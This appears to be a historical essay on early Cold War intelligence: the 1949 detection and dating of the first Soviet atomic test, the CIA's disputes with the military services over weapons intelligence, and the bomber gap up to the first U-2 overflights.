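Poor organisation best explains the memorandum of 20 September, which repeated an old forecast while other parts of the government were establishing that the test had taken place. It explains the forecast itself less convincingly. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He was referring to estimates of Soviet uranium that relied entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Collectors had supplied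 better evidence, and the failure was in putting it together.

Burr says that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but ORE's analysts did not believe that it had helped at all. According to Steury, the CIA still held this view in July 1950. Early that year the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviets. The Soviets could also use the official American history of the bomb project, published in 1945, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work.

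Taking one or two years off the mid-1953 estimate still gives 1951 or 1952, so ignorance of espionage can't explain the whole error. But it probably contributed more than a year or two to the error. The analysts' largest mistake was to assume that the Soviets would take much longer than the Americans had. If they had known that Soviet engineers were using American information, they would have had much less reason to add three years to their minimum estimate. Their belief that uranium was scarce gave them a separate reason to add those years. Together, these two errors explain the date better than any failing of character or organisation.

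### Hillenkoetter before Congress

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter argued before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." The first claim was true only of the estimate's earliest date, mid-1950, and even that was about ten months late. In July 1948 he had told Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was "remotely possible".

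The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, replied by reading out the 1949 estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate" and complained that Hillenkoetter had not assured him that the intelligence organisation would be adequate in future. Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries. He was right that intelligence was hard to collect, but the CIA had received plenty of it from Bitterfeld.

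Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best way to make a bomb "without a little assistance from some place or the other". Hillenkoetter answered, correctly, that Soviet scientists were highly proficient, but his own analysts had expected them to need three more years.

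## How was the first Soviet test detected from the air?

On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet bomb test, an American weather plane collected some of the debris on a filter and carried it back to Alaska. A few officials had insisted on watching for Soviet tests even though the CIA expected the first bomb later, and routine flights had begun only that spring.

### Strauss, Eisenhower and a shortage of money

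General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of the Central Intelligence Group, raised the idea with Groves in September 1946. According to Northrup and Rock's 1966 article on the detection effort in the CIA's journal, Groves thought it feasible but said the instruments and procedures still needed work. In June 1947 Vandenberg's successor, Hillenkoetter, estimated that a complete system would take two years.

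Holloway (1996) credits the urgent efforts that followed to Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American bomb programme. That seems fair because, although the intelligence officers had the idea first, Strauss got planes into the air. He did so against expert opinion. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford write in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, both thought in 1947 that the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb.

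Strauss asked James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, who was watching for Soviet tests. "Hell! We must be doing it!" Forrestal replied, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, but he made a few phone calls and learned that nobody was. Strauss warned that if the armed services would not do it, the Commission would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would then learn that nobody was watching. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the independent US Air Force. Eisenhower's order provided no money and set no priority.

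The Air Force gave the work to a secret office called AFOAT-1, which had three methods to choose from. It could listen for the sound of an explosion, look for its earth tremor, or collect its radioactive debris. Oppenheimer thought the third hopeless at long range, because he expected the particles to be too few and too small to catch. Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small Boston instrument firm called Tracerlab, stayed up most of a night in March 1948 calculating that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles. (His firm was there only because one of its engineers, repairing equipment at an Army laboratory, had heard about a large secret order for radiation instruments.)

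A series of American bomb tests in the Pacific that spring, Operation Sandstone, showed that airborne debris could be detected much farther away than seismic or sound waves. Seismometers more than 500 miles away could not detect even the largest shot, equivalent to 49,000 tons (49 kilotons) of TNT. Acoustic sensors detected that shot at 1,700 miles, but an 18-kiloton shot at only 1,000. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) reports that planes based in the Azores, halfway round the world, caught debris on their filters. Tracerlab became AFOAT-1's main contractor for analysing the debris.

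AFOAT-1 then asked for about $30 million for research, but the Pentagon board that controlled research budgets cut this to $12 million and later to $6 million. The board's atomic committee, under Oppenheimer, would pay for little besides work on debris. The CIA's forecasts probably didn't help AFOAT-1's case. Northrup and Rock quote an intelligence director who complained that the optimistic dates for a Soviet bomb in the December 1947 estimate would lull readers into a feeling of security.

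By the spring of 1949 AFOAT-1 had an Interim Surveillance Research Net. Modified B-29 bombers, known as WB-29s, flew weather patrols from Alaska to Japan and to the North Pole, carrying 9-by-22-inch paper filters outside the fuselage. Every three hours the crew depressurised the plane and put in fresh paper, without having been told why. A Geiger counter on the ground measured each paper's radioactivity in counts per minute, and a high enough reading set off an alert.

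### Alert 112

The net had produced 111 alerts before September, all with natural causes such as volcanoes and earthquakes, so one more high reading meant very little. But the false alarms had given Tracerlab's chemists in Berkeley, California, a lot of practice.

The filter that set off Alert 112 was from a flight between Japan and Alaska at about 18,000 feet and gave 85 counts per minute. Gordin notes that it would not have triggered an alert before 1 August, when the threshold was still 100. However, the next filter from the same plane gave 153, so the old threshold would only have delayed the alert slightly.

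On the Saturday of the Labor Day weekend, the Alaskan station kept re-measuring the first paper and reporting how fast its radioactivity was decaying to AFOAT-1's centre in Washington. Natural radioactive dust in the air mostly fades within hours or a day or so, while fresh fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium nuclei split, last longer. With each new measurement, the staff became more convinced that the paper held fission products. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing had given 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet test.

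The Air Force did not know whether the plane had met the front or the back of a radioactive cloud, so it sent up more planes. On Monday a plane from Guam brought back a filter with more than 1,000 counts per minute. Between 3 and 16 September it flew 92 special flights, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

Tracerlab phoned at 3:30 on the morning of 7 September to report barium and cerium, and phoned again before nine to report molybdenum. All three are fission products, and there was far more of them than nature could explain. Officials still had other explanations to exclude. Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia’s First Nuclear Test*, lists those in Hillenkoetter's memo to Truman of 9 September:

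- a volcano that had erupted in northern Japan a week earlier
- radioactive gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford
- waste from a Soviet atomic plant, or an explosion at one

By then the cloud had crossed North America. With Truman's approval, the Americans warned the British in a teletype conference that it was about to pass north of Scotland. British atomic officials were busy investigating Klaus Fuchs, but they immediately sent up extra sampling flights. Burr notes that their next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence. The British filters were up to about 20 times as radioactive as any from comparable British flights during Sandstone.

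In early 1948, Navy scientists noticed that a radiation counter on a laboratory roof registered more when it rained, because rain washes dust out of the air. They began collecting rain on clean aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, with gutters leading to tanks. They stirred aluminium sulphate into the water to make the suspended particles clump and sink, and chemists worked on the sediment. The Navy had asked for $80,000 for this project, Rainbarrel, which could collect samples only when it rained. In September 1949 it rained at Kodiak from the 6th and in Washington on the 13th. Some of the Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute, far more than the filter paper the Air Force had sent to the same chemists, so they set the paper aside.

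Meanwhile, the budget dispute continued. On 12 September a study panel recommended limiting AFOAT-1's spending for the year to $1.7 million less than it had already committed. By the 16th the research board had ordered AFOAT-1 to stop spending, and AFOAT-1 had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw the order so that it could keep analysing the Soviet bomb.

The Air Force asked Vannevar Bush to head a review panel that included Oppenheimer. The panel compared results from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. It reported on 20 September that the evidence was consistent with the explosion of a bomb much like the first American one, and that other explanations were technically unlikely. British and Navy laboratories had reached compatible results from separately collected samples, so a contaminated plane or an error at Tracerlab was very unlikely to explain the findings.

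On 23 September officials met in the office of Truman's secretary, Stephen Early, to discuss the announcement, and some wanted to wait a few days for fuller analysis. Early took a phone call and told them the President's statement had to go out immediately, because a rumour of the test would be on the street within an hour. Truman then told the public that his government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union.

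### How to date debris

A bomb creates all its fission products in an instant and in known proportions. Each product then decays with its own half-life, the time it takes for half of any quantity to decay. The ratio of a short-lived product to a long-lived one therefore falls steadily, and chemists can use it to work out how long ago the bomb exploded. The ratio does not depend on how much debris the filter caught.

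Call the two products 1 and 2, with half-lives T₁ and T₂, where T₁ is the shorter. If R₀ is the ratio of their radioactivity (1 divided by 2) at the explosion and R is the ratio that the laboratory measures later, the age of the debris is

t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂), where λ₁ = ln 2/T₁ and λ₂ = ln 2/T₂

The readings in this example are invented. Cerium-141 has a half-life of about 32.5 days and cerium-144 about 285 days, so λ₁ is 0.0213 per day and λ₂ is 0.0024. Suppose the ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 starts at 12 and a laboratory measures 9 on 13 September. Then t = ln(12/9)/0.0189, or about 15 days, so the bomb exploded around 29 August. Two forms of one element are convenient because they behave alike chemically, so losing some of the cerium during separation does not change the ratio.

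Tracerlab did this for several fission products and compared the "birthdays" to distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. The ages agree only if all the products formed at once, as in a bomb. A reactor makes them for months. The short-lived products level off as they decay while the long-lived ones keep building up, so the formula applied to reactor debris would give an age of weeks or months from the cerium pair but only days from a shorter-lived pair.

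The precision of the date also depends on which pair of isotopes is used. In the example, an error of 5 percent in the ratio moves the date by more than two and a half days. With molybdenum-99 (half-life 2.75 days) and barium-140 (12.75 days), the same error moves it by about six hours. But molybdenum-99 nearly vanishes within a few weeks, so this pair works only on fresh debris.

The Navy reported that the explosion occurred "probably not earlier than 24 August". Accounts of Tracerlab's date differ. According to Invention & Technology, the firm gave midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, an hour before the actual explosion. Gordin writes that AFOAT-1 settled on 27 August as the probable date, and that the Americans believed this until the mid-1950s. Vandenberg, by now the Air Force's Chief of Staff, gave a range of 26 to 29 August in a letter to the Secretary of Defense on 22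 September. To get within an hour using molybdenum and barium, Tracerlab would have had to measure both ratios to better than 1 percent. If it did name that hour, it was probably lucky, and the Air Force was right to report a range.

### Where the air had come from

The meteorologists knew from the age of the debris how long the air had been travelling. They could then use weather maps to trace the cloud's path back from the places where planes had met it. They had good records for the Pacific, but almost none for the first few days of the cloud's journey, because the Soviet Union did not share its wind measurements.

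They substituted the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind calculated from differences in air pressure and the Earth's rotation. This estimate can be off by 25 percent in either direction. If air travels for five days at an estimated 30 miles an hour, it covers 3,600 miles, give or take 900. The Bush panel therefore placed the explosion somewhere in Asia between 35 and 170 degrees east, roughly from the longitude of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka, a range that covered most of the Soviet Union.

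Acoustic records later gave a better location for the test. The first search of them had found nothing, but a second, closer search found weak signals at two stations. According to Northrup and Rock, these signals identified the test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and a yield of about 20 kilotons. Invention & Technology instead attributes the yield estimate to the quantity of debris combined with weather patterns. Northrup's account is better, because he was AFOAT-1's technical director and his article states that nobody could determine the yield closely in September without acoustic or seismic data.

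### A plutonium bomb with a uranium shell

The debris contained neptunium-239, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. To estimate how much uranium this implied, Tracerlab needed a sample of known origin for comparison. Los Alamos irradiated one over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on Monday. From the comparison, Tracerlab concluded that the Soviet device contained a large amount of natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and can't serve as a bomb's explosive core. The uranium was probably used as a tamper, a heavy shell that increases the yield by holding the core together for an instant longer.

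The chemists found that the mix of fission products fitted a plutonium core. Plutonium and uranium-235 split into the same elements but in different proportions. Plutonium, for instance, yields about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does.

The Navy's chemists also separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain. The trace alone didn't prove that the bomb used plutonium as fuel, because a uranium-235 bomb with a uranium tamper would also leave some. Such a bomb produces neptunium-239, which decays into plutonium-239 within days. A later analysis found that the trace's composition pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

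Invention & Technology calls the Soviet device "a virtual carbon copy" of the Nagasaki bomb and says the likeness showed espionage on a massive scale. The device was a copy, but the evidence of copying came from the case against Fuchs. The debris could not prove it, because chemists could identify the materials and something of their arrangement, but another country's physicists might have reached the same combination independently.

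The finding about plutonium stayed top secret for more than a dozen years. Friedman and his co-authors recall that Sumner Pike, one of Strauss's fellow commissioners, casually mentioned it in an after-dinner speech in October 1949, with reporters present, but that none of the outsiders seemed to notice. According to Burr, spies at the British Embassy told the Soviets how the Americans had detected the test.

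### What the filters could not show

Gordin says the Americans did not know whether this was the first Soviet test, though they had some evidence that it was. In July 1948 a Navy chemist had sampled pond water in the Aleutians and at Kodiak and found no fission products, and the Kodiak rain had been clean from April to August 1949. An earlier test between July 1948 and April 1949 was possible but unlikely.

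Analysts knew much less about how many bombs the Soviet Union had. The debris would have looked the same whether the Soviets had fired their only bomb or had twenty more in store. To estimate the stockpile, analysts needed to know how much plutonium the reactors had made, which they were still estimating from figures for uranium ore and plant capacity. Krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a plant dissolves reactor fuel to extract plutonium, is a more direct guide to production, but bomb debris does not show how much of it the plants released. The debris collected on filters also could not show whether the device would fit in an aircraft.

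In a report of early October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could bomb the north-western United States and return home using the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29. Burr comments that this had little to do with the actual situation. Air Force intelligence had inferred a usable force from a test, with no evidence for the steps between.

### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

The Soviets had kept their test secret partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their weapons work. Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin, and the Americans did speed up. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with potentially unlimited yield, for years, and now Strauss and others pressed for it. Oppenheimer and the Commission's other scientific advisers opposed it at a meeting at the end of October. At the end of January 1950, Truman directed the Commission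 "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, covers the detection and the pressure for the new weapon in a single chapter.

In April 1950 an interagency report called NSC 68 urged a massive increase in military spending. Burr says the loss of the nuclear monopoly had a decisive impact on American policy but was only one of the reasons for NSC 68. Mao Zedong's victory in China came around the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* names the Soviet bomb as one of two shocks in 1949 that convinced officials they had to review national security policy. The same magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, in its account of the hydrogen bomb decision, also cites the quarrel between the Air Force and the Navy over the atomic mission and the spying accusations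 against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official.

These accounts mostly attribute the change to the Soviet bomb itself rather than to the surprise. If the CIA had forecast the test correctly, Truman would still have faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and a Communist China in the autumn of 1949, and Teller would still have had his argument. Time's *The Atom* notes that scientists had always warned that the monopoly would not last, but that it ended even sooner than they had expected. The surprise probably made Teller's argument harder to resist, because officials who had just seen a forecast miss by almost four years had little reason to trust a reassuring one about a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

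The case for the surprise's influence is weaker with NSC 68. Truman had not approved its programme when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the big spending increases followed the invasion. The Soviet bomb may have contributed to the invasion. Burr cites the historian Evgueni Bajanov's view that Stalin approved the attack partly because he was "now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". But Stalin's confidence came from having the bomb, not from the CIA's mistake about the date.

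## Who judged Soviet weapons, and how did service interests enter?

The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) opened on 1 January 1949, less than eight months before the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb. For most of the next decade, it argued with the Army, Navy and Air Force over whether it could study Soviet weapons at all. The services had money at stake, since what they could ask Congress to buy depended partly on what the Soviets were thought to have.

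### A new office at the CIA

Some of the pressure for OSI came from inside the Pentagon. The Research and Development Board, which oversaw American weapons research, wanted to know what Soviet designers were doing, and its chairman, Vannevar Bush, complained in 1948 that the CIA had never begun to meet the board's needs. The board was just as unhappy with the services' intelligence. Weber (1972), in *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68*, thinks the board's pressure may have been the most important outside reason for creating OSI.

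Allen Dulles, William Jackson and Mathias Correa reviewed the CIA for the National Security Council at about the same time. Their report of January 1949, released with the CIA's *Index to the Dulles Report*, says that scientific intelligence might overshadow all other fields in importance but had "no proper coordination of effort". Each service collected what suited its own programme and issued whatever reports it chose. Standing orders allowed this by telling each agency to cover science according to its own needs. The reviewers also criticised the CIA for scattering its scientists across several offices and for producing reports on subjects of its own choosing, in competition with the other agencies.

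Willard Machle, OSI's first head, could at first fill only about half of his 100 posts. In October 1949 he nevertheless got the agency chiefs to approve a directive for a new Scientific Intelligence Committee, with a CIA chairman and members from the three services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Machle used a British definition of scientific intelligence, which covered all research and development up to the start of series production. The services wanted OSI to cover only basic science and leave applied science, meaning weapons, to them. They lost this time because the Research and Development Board backed Machle.

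Weber drafted the directive, so his history is a participant's account. The other main account, Montague's *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence* (1971), also comes from inside the CIA. Both men admit that OSI made enemies unnecessarily. Machle had to resign in early 1950, after his staff used old contacts to extract information from the CIA's own espionage branch.

### The directive of August 1952

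The committee set up subcommittees on guided missiles, electronics, and chemical and biological warfare, and later added two more, on aircraft and anti-aircraft weapons. The services were outraged to learn that Machle's successor, Marshall Chadwell, was considering others in fields that belonged to a single service, such as undersea warfare. In February 1951 the Army's member questioned whether any weapons subcommittee was justified. The committee split three to three between the services and the civilian agencies. Chadwell gave up the two newer subcommittees, but the services kept pressing him to give up the rest.

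Walter Bedell Smith, the Director of Central Intelligence since October 1950, at first seemed ready to defend the committee. Then the services formed their own subcommittees on missiles, electronics, and chemical and biological warfare, and the Army's member moved to abolish the CIA-led ones as duplicates. The CIA's own inspector general concluded that OSI should stop duplicating the services' research. Bedell Smith handed the matter to an interagency group under one of his deputies, Loftus Becker, who already thought the services should have first claim on weapons intelligence. Montague thinks the Director had little choice, because the military members were in effect on strike.

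The result was the CIA's *Production of Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1952), a directive that divided the field as follows:

| Subject | Primary responsibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, military equipment and the research behind them | The armed services | aircraft, ships, guided missiles, radar |
| Basic science, scientific resources and non-military medicine | CIA | mathematics, astronomy, scientific training, blood substitutes |
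| Atomic energy | All interested agencies | |

No agency was to be the final authority on any subject, and any agency could question another's conclusions and record a dissent. The CIA could also study weapons for its own needs, but it would normally get its weapons data from the services, and it was normally to consult the responsible service before circulating such a study outside the agency. A new Scientific Estimates Committee could combine the agencies' contributions to National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), but had no authority to coordinate their work.

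Weber says nothing else in OSI's early years hurt the office as much. He also points out that science is hard to separate from weapons in practice, because engineers keep modifying a weapon throughout its life and each modification may involve new research. OSI exploited this by having a unit for "applied science", which Weber calls a cover name for the analysis of weapon systems. Staff later described the unit's purpose as keeping the services honest.

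### Why atomic energy was different

The 1952 directive left the joint committee on atomic energy unchanged. The committee had existed since November 1946, before the CIA or OSI. It drafted its own estimate of the Soviet atomic programme and sent it straight to the agency chiefs, without involving the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which handled every other NIE. The Board's chairman, Sherman Kent, objected to this from 1953, but his office did not take over the drafting until 1965.

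Weber suggests that the services fought less over atomic intelligence because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran the American programme. The services mostly used this intelligence and seldom produced it. They also accepted that the specialists from the Manhattan Project knew things their own officers did not.

But this committee produced the mistaken date for the first Soviet bomb, one of the worst errors of the period. The services and the CIA had less rivalry in this field than in any other, so the error is a reason not to blame every bad estimate on service interests.

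### Missiles reopen the dispute

By 1955 guided missiles were too important to leave to working groups, so the agency chiefs appointed a committee to work out how to coordinate missile intelligence. It recommended a joint effort that included the CIA. The Defense Department's members refused, probably because agreeing would have conceded that the CIA had a role in the field. Allen Dulles, by then Director of Central Intelligence, complained to the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, that all of them except the Air Force's representative were obstructing the work. Wilson backed Dulles on 9 January 1956, and the Guided Missiles Intelligence Committee was formed on 31 January. In return, Dulles accepted a chairman from the Defense Department.

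The CIA's position improved quickly. From 1956 it operated the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that gave OSI many photographs that did not come from the military services. In 1958 a general revision of the intelligence directives removed the hated list of who could study what and restored the Scientific Intelligence Committee. In 1962 Albert Wheelon, a physicist who had just taken over OSI, became the missile committee's first CIA chairman.

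Outside scientists also wanted the CIA to do more technical work. James Killian, who headed the president's advisory board on intelligence, persuaded the new Director, John McCone, to create a research directorate in 1962. Its first head, Herbert Scoville, had to fight for control of almost everything except the U-2, and resigned in June 1963. Wheelon succeeded him that August on the understanding that OSI would move to the directorate, which McCone renamed the Directorate of Science and Technology. According to Smith, it brought together the people who had developed the CIA's spy planes and satellites, its specialists in electronic signals, and a new Foreign Missile and Space Analysis Center. The CIA could now collect, process and interpret data on Soviet missiles within one organisation.

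OSI lost posts to the new units, and in 1965 a substantial part of its most important work moved to the missile centre.

### How a service's interest gets into a number

Service parochialism is the tendency of an armed service to see the threat that its own budget and mission are meant to meet. It can inflate an estimate without anyone lying. Suppose a service's analysts estimate a rival's missile force by multiplying three things they cannot observe: the number of factories, the output of each, and the share of missiles that goes to combat units. If each of their values is 25 percent higher than a neutral analyst's, their estimate is 1.25³ times the neutral one, or almost double. They could defend each value on its own, and might sincerely believe all three.

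Under the 1952 rules, other agencies had trouble correcting a figure like this. The service held most of the data and wrote the contribution on its own subject. The CIA staff who drafted the NIE could question the reasoning, but they had few facts of their own to support a different figure. If OSI produced a rival study, the service heard about it before readers outside the CIA did.

A service gained from a high estimate of a Soviet weapon when that weapon justified one of its own programmes. It could lose when the estimate justified another service's programme, because the services competed for the same defence budget. Parochialism therefore predicts that a service's estimates will tend to be too high for some Soviet weapons and too low for others.

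Footnotes exposed some of this, but only when the disagreement lasted until the final meeting. If the agencies had already bargained their way to a compromise figure, the text gave no sign that anyone had doubted it. Readers also could not tell how many agencies had reached an agreed figure independently. Three agencies might appear to have confirmed it when only one had worked it out and the other two had accepted its data.

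### Did dissents follow budgets?

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s and of Soviet ICBMs around 1960. These are weak evidence that budget interest influenced its estimates, because the services had a duty to prepare for the worst, which could also explain high figures. The Army and Navy argued for far fewer ICBMs, and their dissent is stronger evidence of budget interest because caution cannot explain a lower figure. Budget interest could explain it, since a large Soviet missile force was an argument for more Air Force missiles and bombers.

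However, the Army and Navy were also closer to the truth about ICBMs, and they may simply have read the evidence better. These disputes are also a small sample, remembered because they were bitter. The 1969 argument over the Soviet SS-9 missile fits the pattern less well, since much of the pressure came from the civilian Secretary of Defense. A better test would compare every dissent, including those on weapons that no American programme was meant to counter, with what the Soviets turned out to have.

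Smith attributes the disputes of the mid-1960s mainly to an increase in data and does not mention budgets. By 1965, for example, the agencies were using the same data and disagreeing about whether the Soviets were upgrading their anti-aircraft missiles. His explanation doesn't rule out the influence of service interests. Ambiguous data can explain why agencies disagree, but not why a particular agency would keep taking the same side.

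As a civilian agency, the CIA wasn't seeking money for bombers, but it too could gain staff and attention from fear of the Soviet Union. After the first Soviet satellite alarmed Congress, CIA officials briefed a Senate committee in 1958 and 1959 on a possible Soviet lead in ICBMs. Weber writes that OSI and the CIA clearly benefited from this chance to show what they could do, and that the sudden demand for briefings and estimates was good for OSI's morale.

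### The services' case

The services had a reasonable claim to judge Soviet weapons. Their officers and engineers designed, tested and operated the same kinds of equipment, and their forces would have to fight against whatever the Soviets built. OSI had much less to offer in its early years. Weber himself calls it "not yet very capable", and a team it assembled in 1954 to study Soviet missiles worked for months without reaching any startling new conclusions. When OSI's deputy head protested in 1952 that the services were incompetent in scientific intelligence, Becker replied that he could not assume their new subcommittees would fail.

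The best evidence against the services comes from the Pentagon's own research board, which needed good intelligence to plan American weapons and found the services' intelligence inadequate. But the board made that complaint in the late 1940s, and Becker could reasonably ask whether the services had improved since then.

The services' expertise also mattered more for some questions than for others. An Air Force engineer was well placed to estimate how far a Soviet missile could fly, but he had no special knowledge of the factories, budget and leaders' plans that determined how many the Soviets would build. The services seem to have partly accepted this. According to Montague, they wanted the CIA's research on the Soviet economy in the same years that they were trying to stop its research on Soviet weapons.

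## How did the bomber gap arise, and what did the U-2 show?

In 1955 the US Air Force, which had primary responsibility for assessing Soviet aircraft under the 1952 directive, forecast that the Soviet Union would have almost 250 new jet bombers by the end of 1957, although Western observers had seen ten. The resulting alarm over a "bomber gap" lasted until CIA U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bomber bases in July 1956, and longer among people who weren't allowed to know about the photographs.

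### Ten bombers over Moscow

An American attaché first saw the new Soviet bomber that NATO later named the Bison at an airfield south of Moscow in 1953. It had four jet engines and looked like an equivalent of the American B-52, which was just going into production. A single Bison flew over the May Day parade in 1954. *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018) describes a CIA memo whose writers thought the plane was probably a prototype.

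A year later, observers at the parade rehearsals saw as many as ten flying in formation. The agencies had expected series production to start in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 of the bombers in service by mid-1957. According to the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), notes for a White House briefing on 27 April, the Air Force now expected the Soviets to have built 55 by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957.

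Many accounts blame the bomber gap on a Soviet trick at an air show that July. According to CIA (1992), the agency's official history of the U-2 spy plane, observers reported more than 30 Bisons that spring and summer, but they were seeing the same ten, which circled out of sight and flew past again. The history gives no source for this. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* more cautiously describes "what appear to have been the same 10 aircraft" giving the impression of at least 20. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a mixed group of ten Bisons and Bears, another new heavy bomber, passed the stand six times. The agencies re-examined their heavy bomber figures for possible deception in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*.

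The story is plausible but poorly documented, and it can't explain the forecast of 247. The Air Force made that forecast in April, before the air show, based on ten aircraft that observers had seen flying together. The forecast implied that the Soviets would have nearly 30 Bisons by mid-July, so a mistaken count of 20 or 30 at the air show would have seemed to confirm it.

### From ten aircraft to 247

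The Air Force first assumed that ten bombers in the air meant at least 17 in existence, since some of any fleet is under repair or elsewhere. It then calculated that production had begun in August 1954, which implies about two aircraft a month up to April 1955. The factory would have to build almost five a month to reach 55 by December, and then average eight a month to reach 247 two years later. The Air Force expected production to peak at 13 a month.

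The briefing notes contain these results without the calculations. Analysts usually estimated a factory's peak output from its floor space. They multiplied the area by the weight of airframe that an American plant produced per square foot each month, then divided by the weight of one aircraft.

To estimate how quickly a factory would speed up, they used a learning curve. Workers need fewer hours for each aircraft as they gain experience, and the hours tend to fall by the same proportion every time total output doubles. If the first aircraft takes h₁ hours, and each doubling cuts the hours to a fraction b of what they were, then the nth aircraft takes

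hₙ = h₁ × n^(log₂ b)

American aircraft makers typically had a b of about 0.8, meaning that each doubling of total output cut the hours needed per aircraft by about 20 percent. At that rate, the 247th aircraft takes 42 percent of the hours of the 17th, so the same workforce builds 2.4 times as fast. If b is 0.9, it builds only 1.5 times as fast. Nobody could tell from a parade which value applied to a factory in Moscow. Time magazine doubted that the Soviets had anything comparable to Boeing's semi-automated B-52 plant in Seattle, and thought they had to build modern warplanes "the hard way".

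The forecast also depended on Soviet intentions, and the Air Force assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a large intercontinental bomber force, as the United States did. The briefing notes show the same mirror-imaging on a smaller scale. Observers at the rehearsals had also seen a large new turboprop aircraft, and officials could not explain why the Soviets would build a second heavy bomber when they seemed to need a tanker to refuel the first. The aircraft was the Bear, which stayed in service decades longer than the Bison.

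Of the 247 bombers, observers had seen ten and the Air Force had inferred seven more. The other 230 depended on assumptions about Soviet factories and plans. The Air Force wanted more B-52s, which gave it a reason to choose high values for these assumptions. But it was right to revise the old forecast, because ten Bisons in the air showed that production was further along than expected.

### The Symington hearings

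In early 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He said the Soviet Union could keep this lead for some time if production followed the predicted curve. His comparison left out more than a thousand American B-47s, medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from overseas bases or with refuelling.

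Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, began chairing hearings on American air power that April. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force as head of the Strategic Air Command, and other witnesses warned that the Soviets were overtaking the United States. Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for B-52s. It did so before the CIA had finished analysing its first photographs of Soviet bomber bases.

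### A camera at 69,000 feet

The aircraft that took those photographs, the U-2, began as a 1954 Lockheed proposal for a jet with the long, thin wings of a glider. LeMay walked out of a briefing on it, saying that his B-36 bombers could carry cameras if he needed high-altitude photographs. The Air Force rejected the design that June, partly because it had only one engine. Scientists who advised Eisenhower backed it, and the CIA ran the programme with Air Force help. Eisenhower thought that sending military pilots over the Soviet Union would look like an act of war, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, so Air Force reservists resigned and flew for the CIA as civilians.

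The U-2's main protection was altitude. On its first flights over the Soviet Union it flew above 69,000 feet, while the MiG-17, the best Soviet fighter when American officers began planning such an aircraft, struggled to reach 45,000. But altitude also made it harder to take detailed photographs. From 33,000 feet, standard aerial cameras could not pick out objects smaller than 20 to 25 feet across, and at twice that height the minimum size would have doubled. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer, designed sharper lenses. The A-2 camera system used on the July flights had three cameras, one pointing straight down and one to each side.

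The scale of a photograph taken straight down is the altitude divided by the focal length of the lens. The A-2's lenses had a focal length of two feet, so from 69,000 feet the scale was 1 to 34,500. A Bison, with a wingspan of about 165 feet, appeared about 1.5 millimetres wide on the film. Baker's lenses could separate 60 lines per millimetre, or nearly 90 across the Bison's wingspan, which is ample for counting bombers parked on an airfield.

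The U-2 could fly almost 3,000 miles, but the Soviet Union was so large that 24 successful overflights covered only 15 percent of it, according to David (2018). That averages roughly 54,000 square miles of new territory per flight, slightly more than the area of England.

Eisenhower worried most that the U-2 flights might start a war or ruin relations with Moscow. The CIA had told him that Soviet radar might miss the plane altogether. In late May 1956 its own Office of Scientific Intelligence concluded that "detection can therefore be assumed", though it doubted that the Soviets could track the plane consistently. The finding had little effect on the officials in charge of the programme. Eisenhower approved the flights in June because he urgently needed to check the claims about Soviet bombers and missiles, but he limited them to ten days.

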